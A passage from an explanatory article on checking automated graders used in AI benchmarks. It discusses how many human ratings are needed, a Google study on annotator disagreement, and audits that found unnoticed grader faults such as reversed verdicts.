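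Rating subjective qualities requires several people for each answer. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, based on five datasets on topics such as toxicity and chatbot safety. About 1,000 ratings were often enough to compare two models reliably if the researchers struck the right balance between the number of examples and the number of people rating each one. Having a few people rate each of many examples worked best for comparing models with the majority opinion. To capture the range of opinion, each example needed more than ten people, so 1,000 ratings would cover fewer than 100 examples.

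The simulations concern human evaluation of models rather than the testing of graders, but the trade-off should be similar. A team testing a grader that matches short factual answers to a key can spend most of its budget on more answers. If the grader judges offensiveness, the team needs more people to rate each answer, and with only 100 answers, its estimate of a 10% error rate would be uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way.

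Google's recommendations, as Lagonsin reports them, don't give a minimum number of labels or an error rate at which a team should reject a grader. The accuracy a grader needs depends on how close the compared models are in performance, so a single threshold would make little sense. A team could instead set its own limit before it sees the results, based on the smallest difference it wants to detect.

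Google also suggests that comparing several graders can help teams notice declining quality without immediate human review. It is a useful warning when two graders start to disagree, but both can make the same mistake, as they did about the missing pictures. Checking the grader also leaves the reference answers unchecked, and these caused most of GPT-5 mini's mistakes on Omni-MATH.

A grader can come to credit a larger share of wrong answers during training, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison with human marks during the run, using new answers each time. This multiplies the amount of marking people must do.

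### Failures that nobody notices

These cases don't show how often an unassessed grader is wrong. People discovered the reversed verdicts because a score of 100% was absurd for such a small model. If the model had been right 97% of the time, 100% would have looked excellent, and the software fault might have gone into the published paper. Omni-Judge had been available for more than a year when Ballon and colleagues published their audit.

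The recorded cases are also a selective sample. Auditors tend to choose popular benchmarks or results that look suspicious, and an audit that finds serious faults is more likely to attract attention than one that finds none. This makes failures look more common than they are. Unrecorded faults have the opposite effect. Nobody has a reason to look for faults that produce believable scores, and companies have little reason to publish faults in graders they use only internally.

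Counting the papers that report a human check would show how common checking is, but not how often graders give misleading results, because an unchecked grader may be accurate and a check on 100 easy answers may miss a serious fault. To estimate how often results are misleading, researchers would need to take a random sample of published results and have people mark some of the answers behind each one. They could do this only where the original team had saved the answers, the grader's full prompt and the exact version of the model.
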